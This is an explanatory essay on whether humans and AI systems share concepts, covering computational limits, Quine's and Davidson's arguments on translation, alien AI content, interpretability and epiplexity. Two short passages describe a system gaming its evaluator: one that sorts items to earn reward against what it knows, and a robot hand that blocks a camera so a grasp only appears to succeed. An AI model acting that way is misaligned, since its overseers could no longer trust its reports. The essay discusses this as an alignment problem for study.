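# Do humans and AI systems share a semantic frame? Computational limits, concepts and the meaning of error

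## What would it mean for humans and AI systems to share a semantic frame?

A semantic frame is the set of concepts, and the standards for applying them correctly, through which a system interprets its inputs. A person uses one to pick out a robin, a fence and a patch of shade in a garden. An image classifier that labels the same scene may use the same frame or a different one. Whether they share a frame, and how anyone could tell, are questions for the philosophy of language, cognitive science and AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. This matters for alignment because people mostly state their intentions in words, and a machine that attaches different concepts to those words will carry out a different instruction from the one its user gave.

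Content is what a word, thought or internal state is about or expresses. The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) uses an 1892 example from Gottlob Frege to show that an expression's meaning is distinct from the thing it refers to. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they differ in meaning, and someone could understand both without knowing that they name the same object.

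A representation is the internal pattern, usually a list of numbers, by which a model or brain encodes an input. Kennington describes a simple way to build one for "apricot" by recording which common words appear within five words of it in a large body of text, then writing the result as a row of numbers. "Pineapple" gets a similar row because it also appears near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" gets a very different one. Modern language models learn their numbers by predicting words instead of counting neighbours. With either method, the numbers are distinct from the content they encode, so two systems can both encode robins using quite different numbers, much as two people with differently wired brains can.

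"Frame" also has an established sense in linguistics, where Charles Fillmore's frame semantics uses it for the background scene that a word calls up. For example, "buy" calls up a buyer, a seller, goods and money, and understanding the verb requires knowing how these fit together. Fillmore's frames belong to words, and a speaker has many of them, whereas a semantic frame belongs to a whole system. *Alignment Games* (2026), a proposal for repairing misunderstandings between people and AI tools, uses "frame" even more narrowly, for the concepts, relations and priorities around which someone organises a particular task.

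### The claim, step by step

The claim that human and machine frames diverge is a chain of five steps.

1. People and AI systems work under different limits of time, memory, computation, data and communication.
2. Because the limits differ, the two compress their input differently: they keep different regularities and discard different details.
3. Because they compress differently, they form different concepts.
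4. Because their concepts differ, so do the standards by which each side counts an output as an error or a success.
5. Because the standards differ, communication about goals fails.

Each step can fail separately. Engineers can impose human-like limits on a machine, which removes the difference that the argument starts from. Different limits may still lead to the same compression if the data contain a regularity so prominent that every learner finds it. Different compressions may convey the same concept, as a map and a set of directions can both convey where the station is. Concepts may also differ without any dispute over errors. An ornithologist and an airline mechanic probably have slightly different concepts of a bird, but they agree that a goose pulled from an engine is one.

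People also communicate about goals across large differences in how they think. In a talk published by Edge, *Humans: Doing More With Less*, the Princeton psychologist and computer scientist Thomas Griffiths describes having to work out what his small children want, although they operate in "an entirely different mode of computation". He builds a model of how a toddler's mind works and looks for the motive that would explain the strange behaviour. This may not always succeed, but it does not require him to think in a toddler's concepts.

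The later steps can also hold without the earlier ones. Two machines with identical concepts will have different standards of error if one trainer penalises missed birds and the other false alarms. A misunderstanding about goals is therefore weak evidence that concepts differ.

### Human limits and machine limits

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) supports the first step and part of the second. Griffiths asks what kind of computational problem human minds have to solve, and explains the features of human intelligence as good solutions to it. He argues that human problems all involve limited time, computation and communication.

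Humans have limited time, so they must learn from little data. They could not have survived thousands of encounters with tigers to learn to recognise one, and even a whole life supplies less than a million hours of experience. Inductive bias makes up for the lack of data. It consists of the factors, other than data, that influence a learner's conclusions. People who build machines can instead supply more data. GPT-3, the leading language model when Griffiths wrote, learned from over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths calculated that a person talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to produce that much.

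People have limited computation, with one brain to do everything, so they break problems into parts and set themselves subgoals. Griffiths gives the example of the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used computers to show that every position can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions form a huge lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred standard sequences, work through intermediate goals such as finishing one side, and can write the method down in a short booklet.

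Griffiths puts the underlying trade-off in a formula from the theory of rational metareasoning, which treats the choice of what to compute as a decision in its own right. A bounded agent chooses the computation $c$ that achieves

$$\max_c \left[\, \max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x\mid a)}[u(x)] - \mathrm{cost}(c) \,\right]$$

where $a$ is an action, $x$ an outcome, $u(x)$ its value, and $p_c(x\mid a)$ the estimate of the outcome's probability that the computation yields. Some invented numbers show how this could connect limits to compression. Let a glance for feathers lead to decisions worth 8 at a cost of 1, and a full anatomical examination to decisions worth 9 at a cost of 4. An agent with those costs should stop at the glance, which nets 7 against 5. Divide both costs by 20 and the examination wins, 8.8 to 7.95. The two agents live among the same animals and want the same things, and they now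 attend to different features. (Later work on epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with a given amount of computation finds in data, measures the effect in bits.)

People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths traces language, teaching and the institutions of cumulative culture to this limit on communication. An AI system has less need of them if its owners can copy its learned state.

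Griffiths concludes that machines free of these limits will have a different "flavor" of intelligence, but his examples concern methods more than concepts, which limits how far they support the larger claim. The human solver and the lookup table solve the cube in entirely different ways, but the solved state is the same for both. He also expects exceptions. Software that must adapt quickly to a new user has little data to learn from, and an autonomous space probe with scarce power and a slow radio link faces all three limits at once, so he would expect such systems to be more like people. On his Princeton page, Griffiths still uses the three limits to distinguish human minds from modern AI systems.

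The gap in data has grown since 2020. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) estimates that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by age 20, and *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) takes about 100 million words as the total a child receives by around age 12. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. That is about 80,000 times even the high human estimate, ignoring that a token is often shorter than a word.

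*Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) cites abundant evidence that people can hold about three or four items in mind at once. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the context window, the stretch of text it can process together. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) gives the documented context windows of several models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists among the advantages of digital systems their operators' ability to copy "lifetime experience" without loss.

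| Limit | People | Current models | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language exposure | 30–400 million words by age 20 | 32–33 trillion tokens | Xie and Alanwar; *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Material held at once | 3–4 items or chunks | 400,000 tokens (GPT-5) to about 1 million | Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan; *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* |
| Passing on what one has learned | No direct copying; speech carries about 39 bits per second | Exact copies of the learned state | Xie and Alanwar; *From AGI to ASI* |

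The figures in the memory row are hard to compare because chunks and tokens are different units. A chunk can be anything that long-term memory stores as a whole, so "IBM" counts as one chunk rather than three. Psychologists also disagree about the form of the human limit. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* (2025) describes one school that posits a fixed number of slots, roughly four, and another that posits a shared resource, with less available for each item as more are added. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* (2025) adds that unrehearsed material fades within 15 to 20 seconds. The machine figure is a maximum. DeepSeek's own retrieval test shows stable performance up to 128,000 tokens and a visible decline after that.

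Copying also has a limit, since it cannot by itself combine what separate models have learned. DeepSeek first trained specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined them by training a single model to match their outputs. This is closer to teaching than to copying, though it can convey far more information than speech.

The table also doesn't show which way the concepts will differ. Xie and Alanwar report that language models' representations recover human category boundaries but drop fine distinctions that people keep, even though the models have more data and memory. The models need some of that extra data. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of models trained on recordings of individual children's surroundings, starts from the observation that language models require many orders of magnitude more words than a child before they do anything useful.

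### Four grades of mismatch

If computational limits do give humans and AI systems different concepts, the differences can be divided into four grades, from smallest to largest: different words for one concept, shifted category boundaries, a concept that one side lacks but could learn, and concepts with no common measure. For example, a person and a machine might each sort six things: a robin, a penguin, a bat, a dragonfly, a drone and a toy kite.

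The person groups the robin with the penguin and calls them birds, and the machine makes the same group but labels it K7. A one-line dictionary removes this difference, as it does for the English and Chinese words for "horse", an example from *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper on how learners form and align concepts. Still, six items are not enough to settle what K7 means. It might mean "animal with a beak", and we would find out only by adding a turtle, which has a beak but is not a bird. Clumsy translation, however, need not indicate a difference in concepts. Kennington takes a paragraph to explain the French *si*, a single syllable that contradicts a negative question, but by the end an English reader understands it.

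Suppose a human and a machine both use the word "bird", but the machine includes robins and bats and excludes penguins. It is using "bird" to mean something like "warm-blooded animal that flies". The two could talk about robins without noticing the difference. *Alignment Games* describes differences of this kind, which are hidden by shared language. They are also common among people. Xie and Alanwar cite a study that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, and estimated 10 to 30 variants in the whole population. The speakers were unaware of these differences because each assumed that the others shared their meaning. So an odd boundary for "bird" is not enough to show that a machine has an alien frame.

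Next the machine groups the robin, the bat, the dragonfly and the drone, and leaves out the penguin and the kite. Its concept is powered flight. The four use their own energy to stay in the air, while the kite depends on the wind and the penguin can't fly. A small child may not have this concept, but she knows about flying and getting tired, so a few demonstrations would teach it to her. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* compares this to introducing "horse" to a culture that has never had horses. It can be done, but it takes a long explanation that describes the animal's anatomy and behaviour and contrasts it with other animals.

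Finally, the machine puts the penguin with the dragonfly and the kite. It sorts a thousand more objects by the same principle and uses the resulting groups to make good predictions. The person studies the groups for a year and still guesses the next item no better than chance. Two sets of concepts are incommensurable when no translation between them preserves meaning. The machine's concepts and the person's need not be incommensurable here, because the machine's rule could be a combination of four hundred ordinary features, each of which the person understands. A translation would then exist but be too long for a person to hold in mind, like the lookup table for the cube, in which every single move is legible. This is a serious practical obstacle, and the limits in the table of limits are enough to produce it. Strict incommensurability requires that no list of features, however long, could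 translate the rule. Nobody can describe such a case in English, because a successful description would be a translation, and Thomas Kuhn and Donald Davidson disagree about whether the idea makes sense at all.

Some writers come close to asserting it of language models. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that human and artificial participants in a conversation differ in kind, so that no common scale fits both, and cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it could talk. On this view, a model takes no part in the shared practices that give human words their meaning. The paper grants that people can understand a model's output within their own practices, which is much more than they could do with the lion. Its argument also does not depend on computational limits, so if it is right, a machine with a human-sized memory, trained on only as many words as a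 person encounters, would be no closer to sharing a frame with anyone.

### Having a concept and acting on it

A machine that sorts items badly may lack the relevant concept, or it may have the concept and not act on it. Suppose a trainer rewards a machine for every item it puts in a box marked "birds", and the machine starts putting in bats and drones. When the trainer later asks what a bat is, with no reward at stake, the machine classes it as a mammal. The trainer should change the reward, because teaching the machine more zoology would not help.

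The forum post *Some thoughts on human abstractions* applies this distinction to human values. Its author once hoped that a language model would learn what people value from human text, so that engineers would only have to point the system at that concept. But the best predictor of human text is the procedure people actually use to judge whether things are good, and that procedure can be fooled. For example, a person watching through a camera can mistake a robot hand in front of a ball for one that has grasped it. A system that had learned this procedure perfectly and tried to satisfy it would have no reason to prefer grasping the ball to blocking the view.

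## Can one mind have concepts that another cannot express?

Whether a machine's concepts could be incommensurable with ours depends on the limits of translation, which philosophers debated for decades about human speakers. W. V. Quine argued that a translator always has more than one acceptable translation to choose from. Thomas Kuhn argued that exact translation may be impossible between scientists on either side of a scientific revolution. Donald Davidson replied that we cannot make sense of the idea of a language that cannot be translated at all. More recently, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued that an AI system could have contents that no human language expresses.

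### Rabbits and mass

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". She checks by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions, and the speaker agrees whenever a rabbit is in view and at no other time. But he would agree on exactly the same occasions if the word applied to brief temporal stages of rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts, as Quine notes in a passage reproduced in *Quine’s Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge*. Wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, and anyone who points at the rabbit points at those too.

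The linguist cannot find out whether "gavagai" refers to a whole rabbit or to one of its parts or stages by asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. An encyclopedia entry, *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, explains that she also has to translate the speaker's word for "same", and can do so in more than one way. Depending on the set of translations she chooses, her question is "Is this the same rabbit as that?" or "Is this a rabbit stage of the same series as that?" The speaker's answer fits both.

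In the garden example, a turtle would help to show whether the machine's K7 meant "bird" or "animal with a beak". Quine chose his alternatives so that no example would distinguish them. In practice the linguist will write "rabbit", but *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) reports that he insisted she has no objective basis for the choice. He held that a question about sameness of meaning has an answer only as far as people's dispositions to speak settle it, and here they do not. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this conclusion applies to the terms and sentences of every language, including "tree" and "rock" in English.

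Kuhn, a historian of science, described the opposite problem. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) quotes a 1970 essay in which he says that words such as "force" and "mass" survive a scientific revolution while the way they attach to nature changes. In Newton's physics, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, and it is the same for all observers, however they are moving. Relativity has no quantity with both properties. Rest mass is the same for all observers, but the rest mass of a whole can differ from the sum of its parts' rest masses. For example, a helium nucleus has about 0.75 percent less rest mass than two free protons and two free neutrons. Relativistic mass, which is energy divided by the square of the speed of light, equals the sum over the parts if one includes the energy that binds them, but it depends on the observer's motion. So neither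 is an exact translation of Newton's "mass".

A physicist can still explain the difference in a few sentences of ordinary English. Davidson makes the same observation about Kuhn, who describes the physics before a revolution very well in the language that came after it.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson ties conceptual schemes to languages. On his account, two people have different schemes only if nobody can translate one person's language into the other's. This replaces a vague question about alien minds with a more precise one, whether there could be a language that is wholly or partly impossible for us to translate.

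The first case is complete failure, where we can translate none of a creature's noises. Davidson believes that any evidence that we cannot interpret an activity is equally evidence that it isn't speech. Rather than assume this, he argues for it from the connection between speech and belief. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must represent himself as believing it, and we could hardly credit a creature with so specific a belief unless we could translate its words. Evidence that it speaks and evidence for a translation therefore tend to come together.

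Davidson doubts that an interpreter would solve this problem. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but we cannot make sense of Plutonian. Davidson asks how we know that the Saturnians are translating. They may tell us so, but we understand them only through our own translation of Saturnian, and a strange enough claim would make us doubt that translation.

A defender of alien schemes therefore needs a way to recognise a language without translating it. Davidson finds two candidates in the literature, that a language organises the world or experience and that it fits experience. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that arranged the same shoes and shirts as ours would share our objects, and a translator could start from those. On the second, Davidson argues that sentences that fit all possible evidence are simply true, so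 an alien scheme would be largely true but untranslatable.

He then denies that we understand "true" apart from translation. He relies on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence $s$ of that language, a statement of the form

$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

where $p$ is a translation of $s$ into the language of the theory. A theory of German in English should yield "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." Without the translation there is nothing to write on the right-hand side. This is the step that carries the most weight, and it is also the one most open to doubt. Tarski's test tells us when a definition of truth is adequate. It doesn't follow that a sentence we cannot translate has no truth value, and Davidson words his conclusion cautiously: he sees little hope for a test of alien schemes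 that separates truth from translation.

For partial failure of translation, Davidson uses a different argument, based on charity. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." (Both are two-masted boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place.) He may have misjudged the mast's position, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, it's more likely that he uses "yawl" for what you call a ketch. You have to work out what he means and what he believes together. With a complete stranger you know neither, so you can start only by assuming that most of what he believes is true by your own standards. Davidson says that charity of this kind "is forced on us", because without it an interpreter would have no translation and so could not identify any mistakes.

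This limits how much disagreement anyone can find, because each difference shows up only against a larger background of agreement. It also makes the remaining differences ambiguous. If a machine classifies bats as birds, we can say that it has a false belief about bats or that it means something else by "bird", and Davidson thinks no general principle or evidence can force us to choose one description over the other. He concludes that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. He adds that we can't say everyone shares one conceptual scheme either, since that claim depends on the same idea of a scheme.

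Davidson's argument allows for more conceptual difference than its reputation suggests. He accepts that one language may have a predicate whose extension no predicate of another language matches, provided that the languages share enough objects for us to locate the gap. He also sets aside, in a parenthesis, cases where translation works in only one direction, and these may matter most with machines. A three-year-old cannot put a conversation about refinancing a mortgage into her own words, but the adults are still using language. People would be in the child's position if a machine could translate everything they say but they could translate only part of what it computes. Davidson could ask, as he did about the Saturnians, how people know that the machine is translating the rest. They would not know for certain, but if it had translated correctly in ten thousand cases they could check, they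 would have some reason to believe that it was also translating the others.

### Alien content

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (Cappelen and Dever 2024) starts from a case close to what Davidson allows. Average lifespans are falling in some community and nobody knows why. Researchers give a data-mining system medical records, weather patterns, crime reports, social media activity and GPS traffic data. The system identifies a crucial factor and finds it in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease that no one had noticed. It might also fit no human category, so that people would not know what sort of thing to look for.

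Here Cappelen and Dever stipulate that no human predicate, simple or complex, matches the machine's. Much of their argument depends on this stipulation. If the system is a neural network, an engineer could write out its weights as a very long predicate in ordinary arithmetic that applies to the same cases. Whether that predicate has the same content as the machine's depends on what content requires. A clerk could apply the formula by calculator for a year and never learn what the patients, the birds and the weather have in common. Someone who takes content to be only a rule for sorting will say that the clerk has the content, but most people would say that he lacks something.

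In the second case, an AI system makes maps, and its makers let it redesign its methods to make better maps. It adopts projections that people find unnatural, represents space in a non-Euclidean geometry, mixes spatial relations with temporal and political ones, and uses symbols whose significance depends on all the other symbols. Eventually people cannot understand its maps. We knew that the data-mining system was classifying things, but here we cannot rely even on the idea of a category. A map need not contain anything that works like a noun or a predicate, so a translator has no obvious place to start.

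Finally, a system may write good English without meaning what the English means. The main example, from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), is a mortgage applicant named Lucie. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which the bank reads as a poor credit rating, and Lucie asks what makes the number mean that. The network's designers trained it on millions of old cases until its outputs approached the scores that human assessors had assigned. With different training data, the same program could have judged political affiliation, so nothing in the digits "550" makes them about credit. The same holds if the system prints "Lucie is high risk". In the 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever add that the outputs of a language model such as GPT-3, if they mean anything, might not have truth conditions and could instead express constraints on probabilities.

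This third case shows that English words do not guarantee English contents, but it gives little reason to think that the contents are alien. The theory in Cappelen and Dever's own book starts from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about credit risk because of their causal history, which includes human assessors who were judging credit risk.

### Do the replies to Davidson succeed?

A follower of Quine and Davidson will object that an interpreter can always run the translation procedure and get some result. Cappelen and Dever have two replies. They name Davidson's 1973 paper on radical interpretation (interpreting a speaker from scratch) as their target, but the replies also bear on his 1974 argument.

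They first say that the procedure may find no match. We might recognise an activity as intelligent and see that it sorts objects into classes, yet find that none of our categories sorts them in the same way. This is a good objection to the view that every predicate has a ready translation, but Davidson did not hold that view in 1974. He allows mismatched predicates when we can pick out the objects being sorted, and we must be able to do that to recognise the sorting at all. The data-mining system is therefore a local failure of translation against a shared background, as with the child who has not yet learned the concept of powered flight. It could show that machines have concepts we lack without showing that their concepts are incommensurable with ours.

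Cappelen and Dever's other reply, which they consider more important, is that Davidson's method of interpretation may not apply to AI systems. An interpreter has to work out a speaker's beliefs and desires along with the meanings of their words, and she can't do this for a system that has no desires and only states loosely analogous to beliefs. Such a system does fall outside Davidson's argument, which concerns speakers. But he would conclude that if speech requires finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, a system without them isn't speaking, and its outputs have no content, alien or otherwise. To resist this, Cappelen and Dever need an account of content that doesn't depend on belief. They also qualify their reply, since they think that something like radical translation might still work if it drew on the purposes people have for the system.

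The map-maker example is a better answer for them than either reply. Davidson's last step concerns sentences, because Tarski's test does, and a map is not a sentence. Suppose a delivery robot steers by the incomprehensible maps and arrives on time in cities it has never visited. That would be good evidence that the maps carry information about streets, without anyone having to translate them. Davidson could fairly say that an observer who recorded the robot's routes could rebuild part of the map in her own terms. But she might recover the streets and miss whatever else the map encodes. The failure of translation would then be partial again, though much larger than a single missing word.

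### The pet rock

Metasemantics is the account of what gives a word or state its content. For human language, the candidates include speakers' intentions, a community's conventions, and causal links to things in the world. Cappelen and Dever argue that whichever candidate is right is only contingently right. "Aristotle" names the man at the start of a long chain of uses partly because English speakers treat that history as decisive, and their names would have worked differently if they had behaved differently.

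If meaning comes from intentions and an AI system has none, any meaning its words have must come from another source, possibly one that no human language uses. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores pages. Alien metasemantics, an unfamiliar way of fixing what words mean, can occur without alien content, and vice versa. A strange mechanism might still give a machine exactly our concept of snow.

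But if strange mechanisms can fix meaning, it is hard to say which mechanisms can't. Cappelen and Dever imagine Alex, who claims that his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. His friend Beth objects that the rock has no intentions, takes part in no conventions and isn't part of any chain of uses. Alex replies that those are human standards, and that the position of a rock's quartz crystals fixes what it says.

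They answer that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics must explain why the proposed facts would produce content. They use recessions as a comparison. Creatures without money or jobs could have a recession, because a decline in barter is also a slowdown in economic growth, but a year in which they all needed haircuts would not be a recession. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, the facts that fix it must be able to explain differences in truth conditions, and the position of quartz crystals can't.

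This works only where we already share a notion of content with the system. For more alien cases, Cappelen and Dever go up a level, to what they call meta-metasemantics, and ask what content is for. On one view, causal history fixes the meanings of names because this lets people pass on information about distant things they know imperfectly. Cappelen and Dever then imagine an AI system that guides the world economy and outputs probability distributions over strategies in certain games. Those distributions count as contents if attributing them to the system makes best sense of it as something that guides an economy well or badly. If even the purpose of content has no counterpart in the machine, we can go up another level, and Cappelen and Dever see no limit in principle to the number of levels.

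This answer rules out the rock, which does nothing that we could explain as using content in its crystals. It also counts against some of Cappelen and Dever's own suggestions. Common Crawl's storage methods have a better case than the crystals, because they affected GPT-3's training, but Cappelen and Dever do not say what purpose of content those methods would serve. The answer also partly supports Davidson. We recognise alien content by finding that it plays a role like the one content plays for us, so any case we can recognise has something in common with our own. But it only has to share a function, whereas Davidson required a translation, so a machine could have content that we recognise but cannot translate.

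### Bridging and integration

If a machine did have contents that we lack, Cappelen and Dever see two ways to deal with it. One is bridging, which means finding a content of our own that corresponds to the alien one. People already do this with each other. Gottlob Frege doubted that two speakers ever attach quite the same sense to a name, but thought that they could communicate if the senses were similar. People also do it when they describe a painting, though the description captures only part of what the painting shows.

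A bridge can also connect contents of different kinds. "Ouch" expresses pain and describes nothing, so no statement translates it. But a listener who hears "ouch" and thinks "she is in pain" has found a statement that serves much of the same purpose. Cappelen and Dever call the result "communication\*", with an asterisk to show that it may fall short of real communication. Building such a bridge requires knowing what purpose the original content serves, which is why they need the account of what content is for. With the data-mining system, a health department might use "exposed to long heat" as a stand-in for the machine's factor. It could then count how often the two differ to learn how much of the extension it had lost, although it could not describe what was missing.

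Integration means acquiring the alien content. Suppose the system flashes a red light for one kind of thing. People could coin the word "gloobish" for that kind in two ways.

With semantic deference, the word's meaning includes a reference to the machine. For example, "gloobish" means "has the feature that the AI system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can stipulate this, but it achieves very little. A person who knows no Greek could equally stipulate that "iliadic" means whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, without learning anything about the poem.

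Under metasemantic deference, the machine determines what "gloobish" means but is not part of that meaning. If the system in fact picks out property P, then "gloobish" means P. Similarly, many people who could not explain what a quark is still use the word to talk about quarks because they defer to physicists, but physicists are not part of the word's meaning. If engineers had trained the system to flash at something else, "gloobish" would have applied to that other thing under semantic deference, but under metasemantic deference the word as we actually use it would still stand for P.

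Only the second kind brings the content into human language, and Cappelen and Dever doubt that people can achieve it so easily. Deferring to someone may involve respecting them as a person who knows more, and an AI system may be neither a knower nor a fit object of respect. Human deference might also be unsuited to acquiring a non-human meaning. If the machine's contents depend on causal contact with other users, people could acquire them by working with it for long enough. If they depend on conventions of trust and truthfulness, people may be unable to acquire them from a system that cannot take part in conventions. Even with better theory, a person whose word "gloobish" means P may still be unable to tell gloobish things from others. Users need that ability, and experiments in teaching people a machine's concepts test for it.

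### Interpreting a system from the inside

Quine's linguist and Davidson's interpreter have only behaviour to go on. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts this with David Lewis's 1974 project, which asked how we could get from all the physical facts about a man called Karl to his beliefs, desires and meanings. This is only a thought experiment for a person, but researchers can have nearly all the computational facts about an AI system: the network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and training history. Chalmers uses the term "computational interpretation" for the attempt to work out a system's beliefs and goals from these facts and facts about its surroundings.

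Two principles guide it. The information principle is that an internal state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. The use principle is that a state represents whatever the system's later processing and behaviour are directed at. Chalmers describes an experiment that used both. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a second program, a probe, to read the position of the pieces from the network's activity. Where the probe indicated a black piece on a square, researchers could alter the activity so that the probe indicated a white one, and the network then made moves that suited a white piece. This change in play makes a stronger case that the network represents the board than the correlation alone, which might have been an accident.

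Evidence from inside a model lets an interpreter reject translations that behaviour alone would leave open, but it does not remove Quine's indeterminacy. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern in one of its Claude models that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and Chalmers notes that other bridges could also activate it. Someone who had only read the model's conversations might have missed that. An interpreter can use the right input to test whether the pattern means "Golden Gate Bridge" or "famous bridge", but no such test exists for Quine's alternatives. A pattern that correlates with rabbits correlates just as well with rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, so the information principle cannot choose between them.

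The use principle looks more promising, but it raises the question about "same" again, this time about the system's internal processes. A system that counted rabbits would treat two ears as belonging to one rabbit. An interpreter can take the counting process to track whole rabbits, or to track parts and group those that belong to one animal, and both readings predict every step of the computation. Quine would also deny that the internal facts are relevant, since he held that only dispositions to speak determine meaning. Rejecting that restriction, as Lewis did, does not rule out the rabbit-parts reading. Chalmers does not discuss Quine's thesis directly, but he grants that theories based on use often leave many indeterminacies.

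Lewis had another remedy, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as reference magnetism. On this view, some things are better candidates for what a word means because they are more natural units of the world, and rabbits are more natural than undetached rabbit parts. This would settle the case if the world has such units. But it does not depend on seeing the machinery, so it would help Quine's linguist just as much.

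Access to a system's internals helps more with alien content than with indeterminacy. Chalmers proposes a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes and aims at. He allows that some entries might be propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express. Engineers would need new notation for these, and it might capture them only imperfectly. This is a form of bridging that starts from the mechanism, so it doesn't require the system to say anything.

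### The lion and the language model

Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein think all this inspection is directed at the wrong place. His remark that we could not understand a talking lion is usually read as resting on the idea that words have meaning within a form of life, the shared activities and responses of those who use them. He also imagined a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation returns. Without a practice in which anyone could check the entries, there would be no difference between using "S" correctly and merely seeming to.

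*Asymmetric Communication* applies this to language models. People alone decide whether an output is correct, people answer for the consequences, and an output counts as a reason or as evidence only if people take it up as one. The paper treats these as facts about the model's position in a practice, so no gain in ability and no discovery about its internal workings would change them. It leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a different position. This view has no room for alien content in present-day models, because on it their outputs have only the meaning that people give them. (The argument also draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of what it is to follow a rule, which matters more for the notion of error.)

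Cappelen and Dever are fairly hopeful even about the lion, which tracks objects and wants things much as we do. AI systems lack the lion's appetites, but their makers built them to draw distinctions that people already draw, such as those between ducks and geese or malignant and benign tumours.

Denson gives a fuller reply in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, using Davidson's argument against a proposal by the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi. Fazi holds that a language model, which has no senses, builds a self-contained world, and that its language does not refer to our world. Denson points out that people do understand what the models write. They notice a false statement or an odd phrase only because they take most of the rest to be ordinary language about familiar things. He attributes this to the models' dependence on the people who wrote their training text. Those people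 had bodies, saw the sea and talked about it. Training breaks the link between any one belief and any one output, but the writers' contact with the world still shapes the outputs as a whole, so human practice is indirectly present in them.

Denson also considers the vectors of numbers inside the model, which no one can translate into English. He does not count this as a failure of translation, because he sees no more reason to regard the vectors as a language than the electrical and chemical activity of a brain. But a state can have content without belonging to a language, so his view is hard to reconcile with the Othello result, in which researchers could read and change a pattern of activity that stood for a piece on a square.

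Denson's reply partly answers the claim that shared practice is missing. It explains why a model's words connect with human life, but it doesn't show that the model can be held to what it writes, the point *Asymmetric Communication* stresses. The reply also depends on the model having learned from human text. The map-maker learned from terrain and its own revisions, with no human speakers behind its symbols, so Denson's argument gives us no reason to expect that we could read its maps.

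## How can a limit on computation change what a system finds in its input?

Cappelen and Dever stipulate that their data-mining system has a concept people lack. Computational limits could explain how a machine might come to have one, since systems with different amounts of computation may find different regularities in the same data. Griffiths's account of human limits makes this plausible for minds. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the idea. It defines an observer as a program with a limited running time, and splits a body of data into the structure that the observer can find and the part that stays unpredictable to it.

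### Two-part codes

The definitions build on the minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed. Under this principle, the best model of some data minimizes the total number of bits needed to write down the model and then the data with the model's help. If the model assigns probability $p$ to an outcome, recording that outcome takes $\log_2 1/p$ bits, so more likely outcomes take fewer bits.

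Suppose a camera at a bird feeder records a 1 for every minute with a bird and a 0 for every minute without, for a million minutes. Stored directly, this record takes a million bits. Birds are present in a tenth of the minutes, and a model that includes this rate might take 100 bits and cut the record to 469,000. If half the minutes are at night and no birds come then, a model with a clock might take 300 bits and cut the record to 361,000. Putting the whole record into the model would leave nothing else to encode, but it would move those 361,000 bits into the model. The model with the clock gives the shortest total for model and record together. Its 300 bits describe the structure in the record, and the other 361,000 describe accidents, such as a sparrow arriving at 9:14 instead of 9:15.

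An observer that could not run a clock would have to use the 100-bit model. The difference between day and night would be of no use to it, and it would attribute the empty nights to chance.

Finzi and colleagues add the time limit. Let $X$ be the data, which in machine learning usually means a whole dataset, and let $\mathcal{P}_T$ be the set of programs that can, within $T$ steps, both generate samples and compute the probability of any given sample. The best model for an observer with this limit is

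$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\right\}$$

where $|P|$ is the length of the program in bits and $P(X)$ is the probability it gives to the data. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy are the two parts of the resulting code:

$$S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P^*(X)].$$

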